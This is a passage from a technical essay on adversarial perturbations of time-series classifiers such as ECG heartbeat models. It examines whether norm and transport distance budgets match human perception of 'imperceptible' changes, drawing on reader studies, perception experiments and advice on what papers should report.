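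The bigger problem is that the readers may not have been able to do the task. They accepted 51.3% of the real heartbeats and 43.4% of the altered ones, a gap of eight percentage points. With only 13 real heartbeats, the first figure is uncertain by about eleven points either way, so the study doesn't establish that the readers could tell real from altered. They were right in 56% of their answers, while marking every picture as artificial would have been right 94% of the time, because 94% of the pictures were altered.

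The readers also didn't agree on which heartbeats looked wrong. If each reader had answered at random, with the group's average probability of saying "natural", the share of "natural" answers would have varied between heartbeats with a standard deviation of about 0.20. The actual standard deviations were between 0.14 and 0.23. Either the attacks made little visible difference, or the readers didn't know what to look for.

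Some evidence supports the latter. One reader told Wessell afterwards that physicians have little experience with recordings of a single heartbeat. They normally see several beats in a row, which lets them compare each beat with its neighbours. Wessell therefore recommends longer recordings for future studies. Including a few crudely altered heartbeats would also have helped, because readers who missed those too would clearly have been guessing.

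A score near chance doesn't prove that the readers lacked skill, however. In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, three board-certified cardiologists sorted 50 ECGs into real and computer-generated and got 52%, 44% and 44% right. Those signals came from a model trained to produce realistic recordings, not from an attack, and with 50 items each score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Still, specialists seem to mistake some artificial ECGs for real ones even when they can see more than one beat.

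Wessell also suggests showing readers the original next to the altered heartbeat and asking how much manipulation it took. This would remove much of the guesswork, but it would also change the task from an oddity judgement to a side-by-side comparison, which could change the ranking of the attacks. In the one ECG200 heartbeat that Wessell plotted under all three pure attacks, the L2 version looked closest to the original and the L∞ version farthest. L2 attacks also moved the samples least on average. Yet L2 came last with readers who never saw an original. If a larger study confirmed this, the distance that best hides a change from someone who has the original would not be the one that makes a curve look most natural.

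### How large a study would have to be

The number of judgements needed for each attack follows from a standard formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.458 and p₂ = 0.400, the result is 7.84 × 0.488 / 0.0034, or roughly 1,100 independent judgements for each attack. Wessell had 168 for the Wasserstein attack and 180 for L2. With samples that small, a true difference of 5.8 points had only about a 20% chance of reaching significance. The difference would have had to be around 15 points for an 80% chance.

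The null result is therefore weak evidence that the distances are equally good, and the ordering in the table is weak evidence for the Wasserstein distance. To detect the difference reliably, six readers would need to see about 190 heartbeats per attack instead of 28 to 30. If all 206 altered heartbeats had come from only the L2 and Wasserstein attacks, the chance of detecting the difference would have risen from 20% to about 55%, with no extra work for the readers.

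The formula assumes independent judgements. If readers tend to agree, six opinions on one heartbeat give less information than six opinions on different heartbeats. The readers here didn't agree, but readers who could see the alterations presumably would, so a study with better readers might need more heartbeats than the formula gives.

### Hiding among other heartbeats

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, define imperceptibility without reference to the original series. They argue that the smallest change that fools a network can still leave a series looking out of place in its class, while a larger change might leave it looking typical. Their camouflage coefficient compares how far the altered series x′ is from the centres of two classes:

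C(x′) = ( ‖x′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ ) / ( ‖x′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ ).

Here i is the true class, j is the class that the network wrongly assigns, mᵢ is the average of all test series in class i (its centre), and dᵢ is the average distance of those series from mᵢ. Dividing by dᵢ and dⱼ adjusts for one class being more varied than the other. Suppose that dᵢ and dⱼ are both 8, and that an altered normal heartbeat is 6 from the normal centre and 10 from the infarction centre. The coefficient is then (6/8)/(10/8) = 0.6. If the coefficient is above 1, the altered heartbeat is closer to the wrong class, relative to how varied each class is, and Wang, Du and colleagues consider the attack a partial failure because the network's answer is no longer surprising.

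The coefficient is meant to measure class membership, which no distance from the original does, but it is a poor measure of how odd a heartbeat looks. As noise on a heartbeat grows, its distances from the two class centres become nearly equal, and the coefficient approaches dⱼ/dᵢ. This ratio is below 1 if the true class is the more varied one, so a very noisy heartbeat would count as well hidden. The class average scores a perfect 0, even if averaging has blurred it into a shape that no heart produces.

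The TSFool attack looks for a series that the network misclassifies even though it resembles its own class. It then takes the most similar series that the network classifies correctly and moves it towards the misclassified one, stopping just before the label changes. A small amount of random noise then changes the label. The result is close to a blend of two real series from the same class, which probably explains much of why it looks natural.

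Wang, Du and colleagues tested the coefficient on 65 volunteers aged 18 to 60, using ECG200. Each volunteer answered two types of question, seven of each. In one type, volunteers saw the same altered heartbeat in red over two clusters of blue curves, one for the true class and one for the wrong class, and judged which cluster it fitted better. They chose the true class in 258 of 455 answers (57%) and the wrong class in 164, and the other 33 answers were neutral.

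The results varied widely between heartbeats, which the total doesn't show. For one heartbeat, 55 of the 65 volunteers chose the true class and 4 chose the wrong one, but for another, 48 chose the wrong class. More volunteers chose the true class than the wrong one on five of the seven heartbeats. A result at least that good would happen 23% of the time if each heartbeat were a coin toss. Adding volunteers wouldn't help much, because the result depends mainly on which seven heartbeats they see. The volunteers also matched a curve to a cluster, rather than judging its class as a cardiologist would. *Time Series Information Visualization* (2025) illustrates how individual curves become harder to follow when a chart holds ten instead of three. When a red line is drawn over a mass of blue ones, people can probably see whether it strays outside the mass more easily than whether its shape is right.

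The other type of question showed the true class twice, once with a heartbeat altered by TSFool and once with the same heartbeat altered by projected gradient descent. TSFool got more votes on all seven heartbeats, with 396 of the 455 votes overall against 45 for projected gradient descent. The average coefficients on ECG200 were 0.63 for TSFool and 0.97 for projected gradient descent, as the theory would predict.

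But nearly any distance would have predicted the volunteers' preference for TSFool. Relative to the range of the data, the average perturbation on ECG200 was 4.41% for TSFool and 9.22% for projected gradient descent, so the volunteers may have preferred the smaller change. The two methods also change the curve in different ways, since TSFool blends real heartbeats and projected gradient descent tends to produce square waves. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which was in the same experiments, would have been a better comparison because its average perturbation on ECG200 was also 4.41%, but its coefficient was 0.95. If volunteers had still preferred TSFool, the size of the change could not have been the reason. Even then, the vote would not have tested the Wasserstein distance, which neither attack used.

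### Which curve looks most alike?

Researchers who study charts have asked whether programs that search for similar curves return the ones that people would choose.

Gogolou, Tsandilas and colleagues, in *Comparing Similarity Perception in Time Series Visualizations*, used recordings of brain activity from a patient with epilepsy. Participants saw a short stretch around a suspected epileptic spike and picked the most similar of four others. In one experiment, with 18 people, two of the four were good matches by dynamic time warping (with a band of 10%) and two by Euclidean distance. In the other, 18 different people chose between Euclidean matches found before and after standardising each stretch, which removes differences in height and vertical position. Everyone saw the original curves, not standardised or warped versions.

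Each person did the task with line charts, with horizon graphs, which cut the vertical range into coloured bands and overlay them to save space, and with colourfields, which show each value only as a colour. The table gives the average ratio between choices of the two best matches.

| Chart | DTW to Euclidean | Standardised to unstandardised |
|---|---|---|
| Line chart | 1.87 | 1.33 |
| Horizon graph | 2.64 | 0.56 |
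| Colourfield | 1.23 | 1.55 |

On line charts, people chose the DTW match almost twice as often as the Euclidean one, so they evidently gave less weight to small timing differences than a pointwise norm does. The preference for standardised matches was weaker, and individuals varied too much for the 1.33 to be clearly different from 1. Participants agreed with each other only moderately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, their choices on line charts scored 0.44 in the timing experiment and 0.33 in the other.

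The experiment exaggerates how often DTW and Euclidean distance lead to different choices, because Gogolou and colleagues kept only stretches for which the two produced clearly different matches. They also shifted the curves sideways at random to prevent point-by-point comparison. That suits a search tool, but makes the task quite unlike comparing an original and its altered copy side by side. Someone who picks a delayed spike as the best of four matches can still see that it is delayed.

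Earlier studies had similar results. Gogolou and colleagues report that when Eichmann and Zgraggen had crowd workers rank curves by their similarity to a sketch, DTW came closest to the human ranking. They also report that Correll and Gleicher found that most transformations of simple patterns did not lower people's similarity ratings. No single algorithm matched those ratings. These findings favour distances that tolerate some movement in time, which could include a graph-based transport distance with a moderate penalty for movement. They do not support the value-based Wasserstein distance, which would also treat a reversed curve as identical to the original.

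### Peaks, noise and redrawn curves

People's sketches of a curve are a rough guide to what they noticed in it. In *Expressive Time Series Querying with Hand-Drawn Scale-Free Sketches*, Mannino and Abouzied (2018) asked 150 crowd workers to redraw marked stretches of eight line charts, including two ECGs. The workers could look back at the chart but couldn't see it while drawing. Other workers then voted on whether each sketch was a valid picture of the original, and 930 of the 1,200 passed.

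The valid sketches mostly kept the peaks, troughs and slopes, and more pronounced features were more likely to appear. Only 11% were incomplete, for example with one of seven peaks missing. The sketches were less accurate in their proportions. Most couldn't be fitted to the original by scaling them evenly, and people exaggerated the width or depth of individual peaks. The voters accepted these distortions, which suggests they judged the sketches more by the sequence of features than by exact heights and widths.

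People seem to perceive noise differently. In *Visual Stenography*, Proma, Correll and colleagues found that people redrawing noisy line charts reproduced trends, peaks and valleys fairly faithfully but only roughly suggested noise and repeating cycles. Some tried to keep the noise, while others smoothed it away. They evidently knew that a line was jagged but did not remember where each jag was. Replacing a curve's noise with similar noise might therefore go unnoticed, even though it changes nearly every sample, while adding the same amount of noise to a smooth curve would give it a new texture. Both changes can have the same L1 and L2 distances from the original curves.

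Drawing is only indirect evidence, since people can see differences that they can't draw. But together with the matching experiments, it suggests a rough order for line charts. People are fairly tolerant of a change in vertical position or overall height, and of a modest shift or stretch in time. They are much less tolerant of an added or missing peak, and a narrow spike is an extreme case of an added peak. When Wang, Du and colleagues changed one value in an ECG200 heartbeat by 37.72%, the change was easy to see, while a change of the same size to one pixel of a photograph was hard to spot.

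A change that a general viewer tolerates may still matter to an expert, especially one who is assigning a class. The neuroscientists who supplied the brain recordings to Gogolou and colleagues said that epileptic spikes vary in duration and height, but that a spike can sometimes be too small to count. They couldn't give a threshold because it depends on the background activity before and after the spike. An attacker could therefore change a spike's class by making the background noisier, without altering the spike itself. Similarly, a cardiologist may care about a small change in the width of a heartbeat wave that a volunteer would ignore.

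### The chart matters too

In experiments by Gogolou and colleagues, the same people gave different answers when they compared the same curves on different types of chart. Horizon graphs nearly reversed the result for standardised matches, probably because a small rise can push part of a curve into the next band and change its colour. For example, raising a heartbeat by 0.1 could be obvious on a horizon graph even if it were invisible on a line chart.

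The scale of the vertical axis has a similar effect. Matplotlib, the software Wessell used to draw the heartbeats, fits the axis to the curve by default, so two heartbeats that differ only in vertical position or overall height look identical except for the numbers on the axis. A shared axis makes both differences visible. Automatic scaling also makes a tall spike compress the rest of the curve. If one sample of the 96-sample ramp rises by 24, the other 95 samples shrink into a sixth of the chart's height or less.

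*Sizing the Horizon* (Heer, Kong and Agrawala, 2009) found that people estimate differences between values less accurately as charts get shorter. Gogolou and colleagues plotted each curve in a strip 501 pixels wide and 60 pixels high. If such a strip covers six standard deviations, a change of 0.1 standard deviations is one pixel. On a chart 600 pixels high covering the same range, it is ten pixels, so an L∞ budget of 0.1 that looked safe in the strip may not be safe there.

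The proportions of a chart change how some perturbations look more than others. In the 60-pixel strip, a zigzag of ±0.1 on a flat stretch of a 96-sample heartbeat has sides that slope at about 21 degrees, and it looks like a slight ripple. In a chart of the same width but 600 pixels high, the sides slope at about 75 degrees and the zigzag looks jagged. Raising the whole heartbeat by 0.1 doesn't alter its slope anywhere, and delaying it by one sample moves it about five pixels to the right on both charts. Gogolou and colleagues expect line charts with less vertical space to hide small patterns and emphasise large peaks and valleys, though they did not test this.

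The way a curve is drawn can reveal that its image is synthetic. *GenECG* redrew genuine ECG recordings as synthetic images, and healthcare professionals could at first tell them from real-world ECGs 63.9% of the time. *GenECG* then used their comments to improve the images, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. Because the underlying recordings were genuine, the professionals had probably noticed the drawing rather than the heartbeat.

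## What an imperceptible perturbation should mean

Calling a perturbation imperceptible because it fits a distance budget relies on two premises. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, treat them as two separate conditions:

- Necessity: every change that people would miss is within the budget.
- Sufficiency: people would miss every change within the budget.

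A defender needs the ball to contain every unnoticed change (necessity), since a model that is robust throughout the ball may still fail on unnoticed changes outside it. Anyone who trains a network against the ball also needs every change inside it to go unnoticed (sufficiency). If the ball around a normal heartbeat contained a real infarction, the training would teach the network to label that infarction as normal. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) studies errors of this kind, in which the true label changes and the model's answer does not. An attacker needs less than either premise, because only the series the attack produces have to escape notice.

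Sharif and colleagues tested sufficiency on images with 399 participants, who picked one of ten labels for each image. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images altered by about the same distance but in ways meant to mislead people as well as the network. The table gives the share of correct labels.

| Limit | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Meant to mislead people too |
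|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (share of pixels changed), about 5% | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These are class judgements, which tolerate larger changes than the other two tasks. People who label two images differently could surely tell them apart side by side, so all three budgets fail sufficiency by a wide margin. As evidence against necessity, Sharif and colleagues point to slightly rotated or shifted photographs. These still look like the originals, but their L∞ distance from them is at least 0.87 out of 1, and defences built for norm balls fail against them.

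### Pairs of changes that rule out every budget

A larger budget makes necessity (including every change that people miss) easier to satisfy and sufficiency (excluding every change that they notice) harder, so a counterexample at one radius may only mean that the radius is wrong. But no radius satisfies both conditions if a change that people miss is at least as far from the original as one that they notice, because any budget that includes the first also includes the second.

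The next table gives such a pair for each distance, using the 100-sample series that is flat apart from a pulse of height 1 at samples 21 to 24.

| Distance | Change that is hard to notice | Size | Change that is easy to notice | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Move the pulse one sample later | 1 | Add a spike of height 1 at sample 70 | 1 |
| L2 | Move the pulse one sample later | 1.41 | Add a spike of height 1 at sample 70 | 1 |
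| Value-based Wasserstein | Raise every sample by 0.01 | 0.01 | Move the pulse 40 samples later | 0 |
| Time-based, by the cumulative-sum formula | Raise every sample by 0.01 | 50.5 | Add +1 and −1 in alternation | 50 |
| DTW, no band | Raise every sample by 0.01 | 1 | Widen the pulse from 4 samples to 40 | 0 |

Nobody has tested these pairs on readers, and a one-sample delay might be visible on a very wide chart. There is much less doubt about the easily noticed changes. Even with a band of five samples, the DTW distance is still zero when the pulse widens from 4 samples to 14.

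Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, ran a test of this kind with people. Participants strengthened a perturbation step by step until the image looked different from the original. One perturbation changed 288 randomly chosen red values in a picture of a cat, and another changed 288 red values around the cat's eyes. At equal strength, the two perturbations are the same size under every Lp norm. But the median participant noticed the change around the eyes at a strength of 37 and the scattered one at 62. At a strength of 50, most people would see the change around the eyes and miss the scattered one, so no Lp budget can be right for both.

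They also tested a version of the Wasserstein distance that treats each image as a distribution on a line. Participants noticed a change to a small rectangle at a much smaller Wasserstein distance than a change to the whole image. The whole-image change resembles lifting a curve, which is hard to see but uses up a Wasserstein budget quickly.

No measure that Sen and colleagues tried fitted the data well, but the L3 norm (the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes) came closest. Raising every sample of a 96-sample heartbeat by 0.25 is the same size as a single spike of 24 under L1, 2.45 under L2, 1.14 under L3 and 0.25 under L∞. Results from photographs may not apply to curves, but an experiment can measure how tall a spike has to be before it is as noticeable as a slight lift of the whole curve.

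### The best case for each side

Norms are simple. L∞ has no settings to choose, it can be drawn as a band around the curve, and methods for certifying a model's robustness to L∞ perturbations are well developed. Perturbation budgets are also comparable across papers that state their units.

A small enough L∞ budget can satisfy sufficiency too. In a strip where 0.1 standard deviations take up one pixel, a budget of 0.05 hardly moves the line. Small L2 and time-based budgets also satisfy it, since neither lets any sample change by more than the budget. The value-based distance and DTW do not, because each can be zero even when the change is obvious. However, a time-based budget of 0.05 would limit a lift of the 100-sample series to about 0.00001, so it satisfies sufficiency by excluding nearly all perturbations.

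A convenient norm doesn't necessarily model perception. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms. About a fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match perception, and half used them because other papers did.

The case for transport and alignment distances is that a perturbation can be imperceptible without having a small Lp norm. Heartbeats naturally come a little early or late, and the people who matched curves on line charts tolerated small differences in timing. If neighbouring samples on the side of the main spike differ by one standard deviation, a one-sample delay produces a change with an L∞ norm of at least 1, so a certificate for an L∞ budget of 0.1 does not cover it. Wang and colleagues and Belkhouja and colleagues are right that this is a gap. Their distances close part of it, but they also allow changes that nobody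 would call natural.

The graph-based transport distance is the best single candidate because it explicitly penalizes displacement in time. It still fails the test if the penalty is badly chosen. With a very low penalty it behaves like the value-based distance, and with a high one it becomes L1/n, which assigns a smaller distance to the added spike than to the one-sample delay.

### A Wasserstein limit inside an L-infinity limit

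The two-step projection suggests a compromise, in which an altered series must satisfy both an L∞ limit and a Wasserstein limit. The L∞ limit removes the worst members of the Wasserstein ball. With an L∞ radius of 0.1, an attacker can't reverse a heartbeat or move its main spike, since some samples would change by far more than 0.1. This restores sufficiency, provided that people miss everything in an L∞ ball of that radius. (The published attack would need a final check, since its Wasserstein step can undo the L∞ limit.)

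But the joint ball is a subset of the L∞ ball, so it excludes the one-sample delay and all other large but harmless displacements, which were the reason for using transport. A model that is robust throughout the L∞ ball is also robust throughout the joint ball, so adding the Wasserstein limit doesn't expose it to any new perturbations.

The Wasserstein limit also rules out the wrong perturbations. On the 96-sample ramp, with an L∞ limit of 0.25 and a value-based limit of 0.02, the joint budget allows a zigzag of the full 0.25 because its value-based distance is 0.018. A lift has to stay below 0.02, even though it is surely harder to see than the zigzag.

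Sharif and colleagues give a general rule for combining conditions on a perturbation. If one condition wrongly excludes some imperceptible changes, also requiring a second condition still excludes them. Accepting changes that satisfy either condition lets in every perceptible change that either one allows.

The rule still allows one useful combination. Suppose people miss every change in a small L∞ ball and also miss any delay of up to one sample. A budget that accepts either kind of change then still satisfies sufficiency, and it covers more of the unnoticed changes than either limit alone. An attacker may also want to delay the heartbeat and then add a small perturbation. People might notice the two changes together even if they miss each one separately, so someone would have to test them together.

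Joint limits can also give stronger evidence of a model's weakness, because the attack has to succeed within a smaller set of allowed perturbations. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, took image attacks with an L1 budget and also capped the change to any single pixel value. Over 18 combinations of attack, network and data set, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success under caps of at most 32/255, while the median peak change fell by 80%. The attacks evidently did not depend on conspicuous changes to a few pixels.

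An attack's success depends heavily on how it enforces a joint limit. Shirian and colleagues found that projecting onto the joint ball after every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more success than clipping a finished perturbation. In one setting, the tighter limit raised success from 63.5% to 67.25%. They attribute such rises to the search, since a smaller ball can't contain more successful perturbations than a larger one.

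### Limits on place, frequency and smoothness

Recent work often adds a second kind of limit to a norm instead of looking for a better distance. Each limit assumes a particular observer, though few papers name one. The original argument for L∞ assumed a digital device that rounds off small differences. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the choice of L∞ reasonable but arbitrary, because people also respond to the number of pixels that change.

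SFAttack, the method in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, assumes that people overlook changes that are confined to a small area or oscillate quickly. It first finds a shapelet, the short stretch of a series that best separates its class from the others. It puts most of the perturbation there, scaling the part outside the shapelet to a tenth of the L2 norm of the part inside. It then removes the perturbation's slow waves and enlarges the fast ones to restore the L2 norm.

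The evidence that the perturbations are imperceptible is that their L2 norm is about 17.4% smaller than that of earlier attacks, at comparable success rates. L2 does not depend on where a change lies or how fast it oscillates, so this result can't support either assumption about the eye. The assumption about place is especially doubtful for experts. A cardiologist probably looks first at the stretch that best separates two kinds of heartbeat, and participants in the cat experiment noticed changes around the eyes sooner than scattered ones.

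Two papers disagree about which frequencies make earlier gradient attacks visible. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* attributes their visibility to slow components such as square waves, while *GENADA* describes the visible artefacts as high-frequency. Both descriptions fit a square wave, which has flat plateaus and sharp jumps. Its slowest component carries about 81% of its power, and the faster components sharpen the jumps. Specialists who recognise square waves in an ECG could be reacting to the plateaus or the jumps.

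*GENADA* also mentions smoothness over time as a property that a learned attack could respect. Its experiments impose only an L∞ limit, between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised data, and it leaves better concealment to future work. In the version that moves every sample by the full budget, the changes to neighbouring samples can differ by up to 0.8. A smoothness limit would cap this difference, |δᵢ₊₁ − δᵢ|, allowing a gradual lift but excluding a zigzag.

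This is the reverse of SFAttack's filter, and a perturbation that strictly followed both rules would be almost zero. Which rule suits human readers probably depends on how noisy the curve already is. SFAttack's filter also keeps the oscillations that the time-based Wasserstein distance weights least, so a low score on that distance would not be independent support for the filter.

### Limits from the record and the sensor

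A forecasting model reads a long record through overlapping windows, so each value appears in many of them. Ordinary attacks perturb every window separately and can change the same time point differently each time. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* requires one change per time point. For a record of 1,000 values, with windows of 96 values and forecasts of the next 24, this rule reduces the number of separate changes an attack chooses from 84,576 to 976.

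The observer here is a detector, such as a program that compares new inputs with stored values. The rule makes a perturbation possible in a fixed historical record, but it doesn't make the perturbation harder to see on a plot, so it can only supplement a distance budget. The method adds up gradients from every window that contains a time point, including later windows. This suits someone editing an archive better than someone tampering with a live sensor, who must choose each change before the later values exist.

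Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, start from a physical process. At the particle-physics laboratory CERN, bent crystals steer stray particles out of the beam of the Large Hadron Collider. While a crystal rotates, two monitors record radiation, and a neural network judges from the two curves whether the crystal is aligned. The perturbation at time t in channel c has the form

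δ(t, c) = σ(c) · [ 0.10 · u(t) + 0.02 · v(t, c) ],

where σ(c) is the channel's standard deviation and u and v lie between −1 and 1. Both channels share u because both monitors respond to the same beam, while v stands for each monitor's own noise. Fink and colleagues chose 0.10 and 0.02 as a cautious upper bound on the noise in ordinary recordings. In units of their standard deviations, the changes to the two channels can differ by at most 0.04. A plain L∞ limit of 0.12 would let them differ by 0.24.

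Training on such perturbations raised the network's accuracy under attack from 79.4% to 86.2% and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered data. Fink and colleagues also applied the consistency rule to sliding windows. A single perturbation of one recording changed the label from aligned to partly aligned over a run of neighbouring windows.

Fink and colleagues found a further problem with budgets on standardised data. Changing one sample of a standardised window moves the window's mean away from 0, so even a tiny L∞ ball contains inputs that the network could never receive. In one test with a plain L∞ ball, the network seemed to give the correct answer on only 9.5% of the windows under attack. When they discarded changes that could not occur, the figure was 76.7%.

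Published attacks on standardised heartbeats have the same weakness. If a clinic's software standardises each heartbeat before classifying it, that step removes a lift of the raw recording, so raising Wessell's curve by 0.25 would be harmless. The lift tests necessity only where an attacker can alter the data after standardisation, or where the network takes raw voltages as input.

Noise limits can show whether a sensor could produce a change, but not whether anyone would notice it. Real noise rarely falls into the most damaging pattern, but an attacker can choose any pattern within the limits. A program that checks whether the noise looks random might therefore flag a perturbation that a human operator would miss.

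### What a paper should report

A definition of "imperceptible" must specify an observer, a task and a display. Under a workable definition, a perturbation is imperceptible if the observer flags altered series no more often than genuine ones. This comparison is essential because Wessell's medical readers rejected almost half of the real heartbeats.

If a paper uses a transport or alignment distance, readers also need enough detail to recompute it:

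- How the curve became a distribution. This means what carries the mass and where it lies, how the calculation handles negative values and unequal totals, and which function the code calls with which inputs.
- The units. A budget may be a sum or an average over samples, in millivolts or standard deviations, and may apply before or after standardisation.
- The price of time. For graph-based transport this is λ, and for DTW the width of the band. Both should refer to seconds, because a price of 0.1 per sample means 12.5 per second at 125 samples a second and 25 per second at 250.

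Comparisons between attacks should use matched success rates and several distances. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing image attacks at a fixed budget can reverse their ranking. At one fixed L∞ budget, stronger attacks looked worse than weaker ones. When the budget was varied to match success rates, the stronger attacks scored better on almost every measure of image quality. Papers should also report the distances that the attacks actually reached, since an attack may use only part of its budget.

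A distance is hard to interpret without something familiar to compare it with. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses a learned image distance to compare its perturbations with two harmless edits. The perturbations average 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the image again as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The paper calls its perturbations small but does not claim that they are invisible. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, likewise avoids calling its perturbations imperceptible based on such scores.

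All the heartbeats in ECG5000 come from one recording of one patient, so the distances between pairs of normal beats could provide a natural scale for perturbations measured by L2, DTW and each form of transport. A perturbation that is small on this scale wouldn't necessarily be imperceptible. Even if two genuine beats are 3 apart, other changes of size 3 may not look genuine, and two genuine beats can look plainly different side by side.

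Thresholds for a side-by-side comparison have to come from people, and the method Sen and colleagues used for images would transfer easily to curves. Participants would strengthen a lift, a zigzag, a delay or a single spike until the curve first looked different from the original. The best distance would assign nearly the same value to all these just-noticeable changes. Because the test involves no classifier or attack, the result would not depend on how well an attack searches for perturbations. The image study's 68 participants took 33 minutes on average and received $5 each, or $340 in all.
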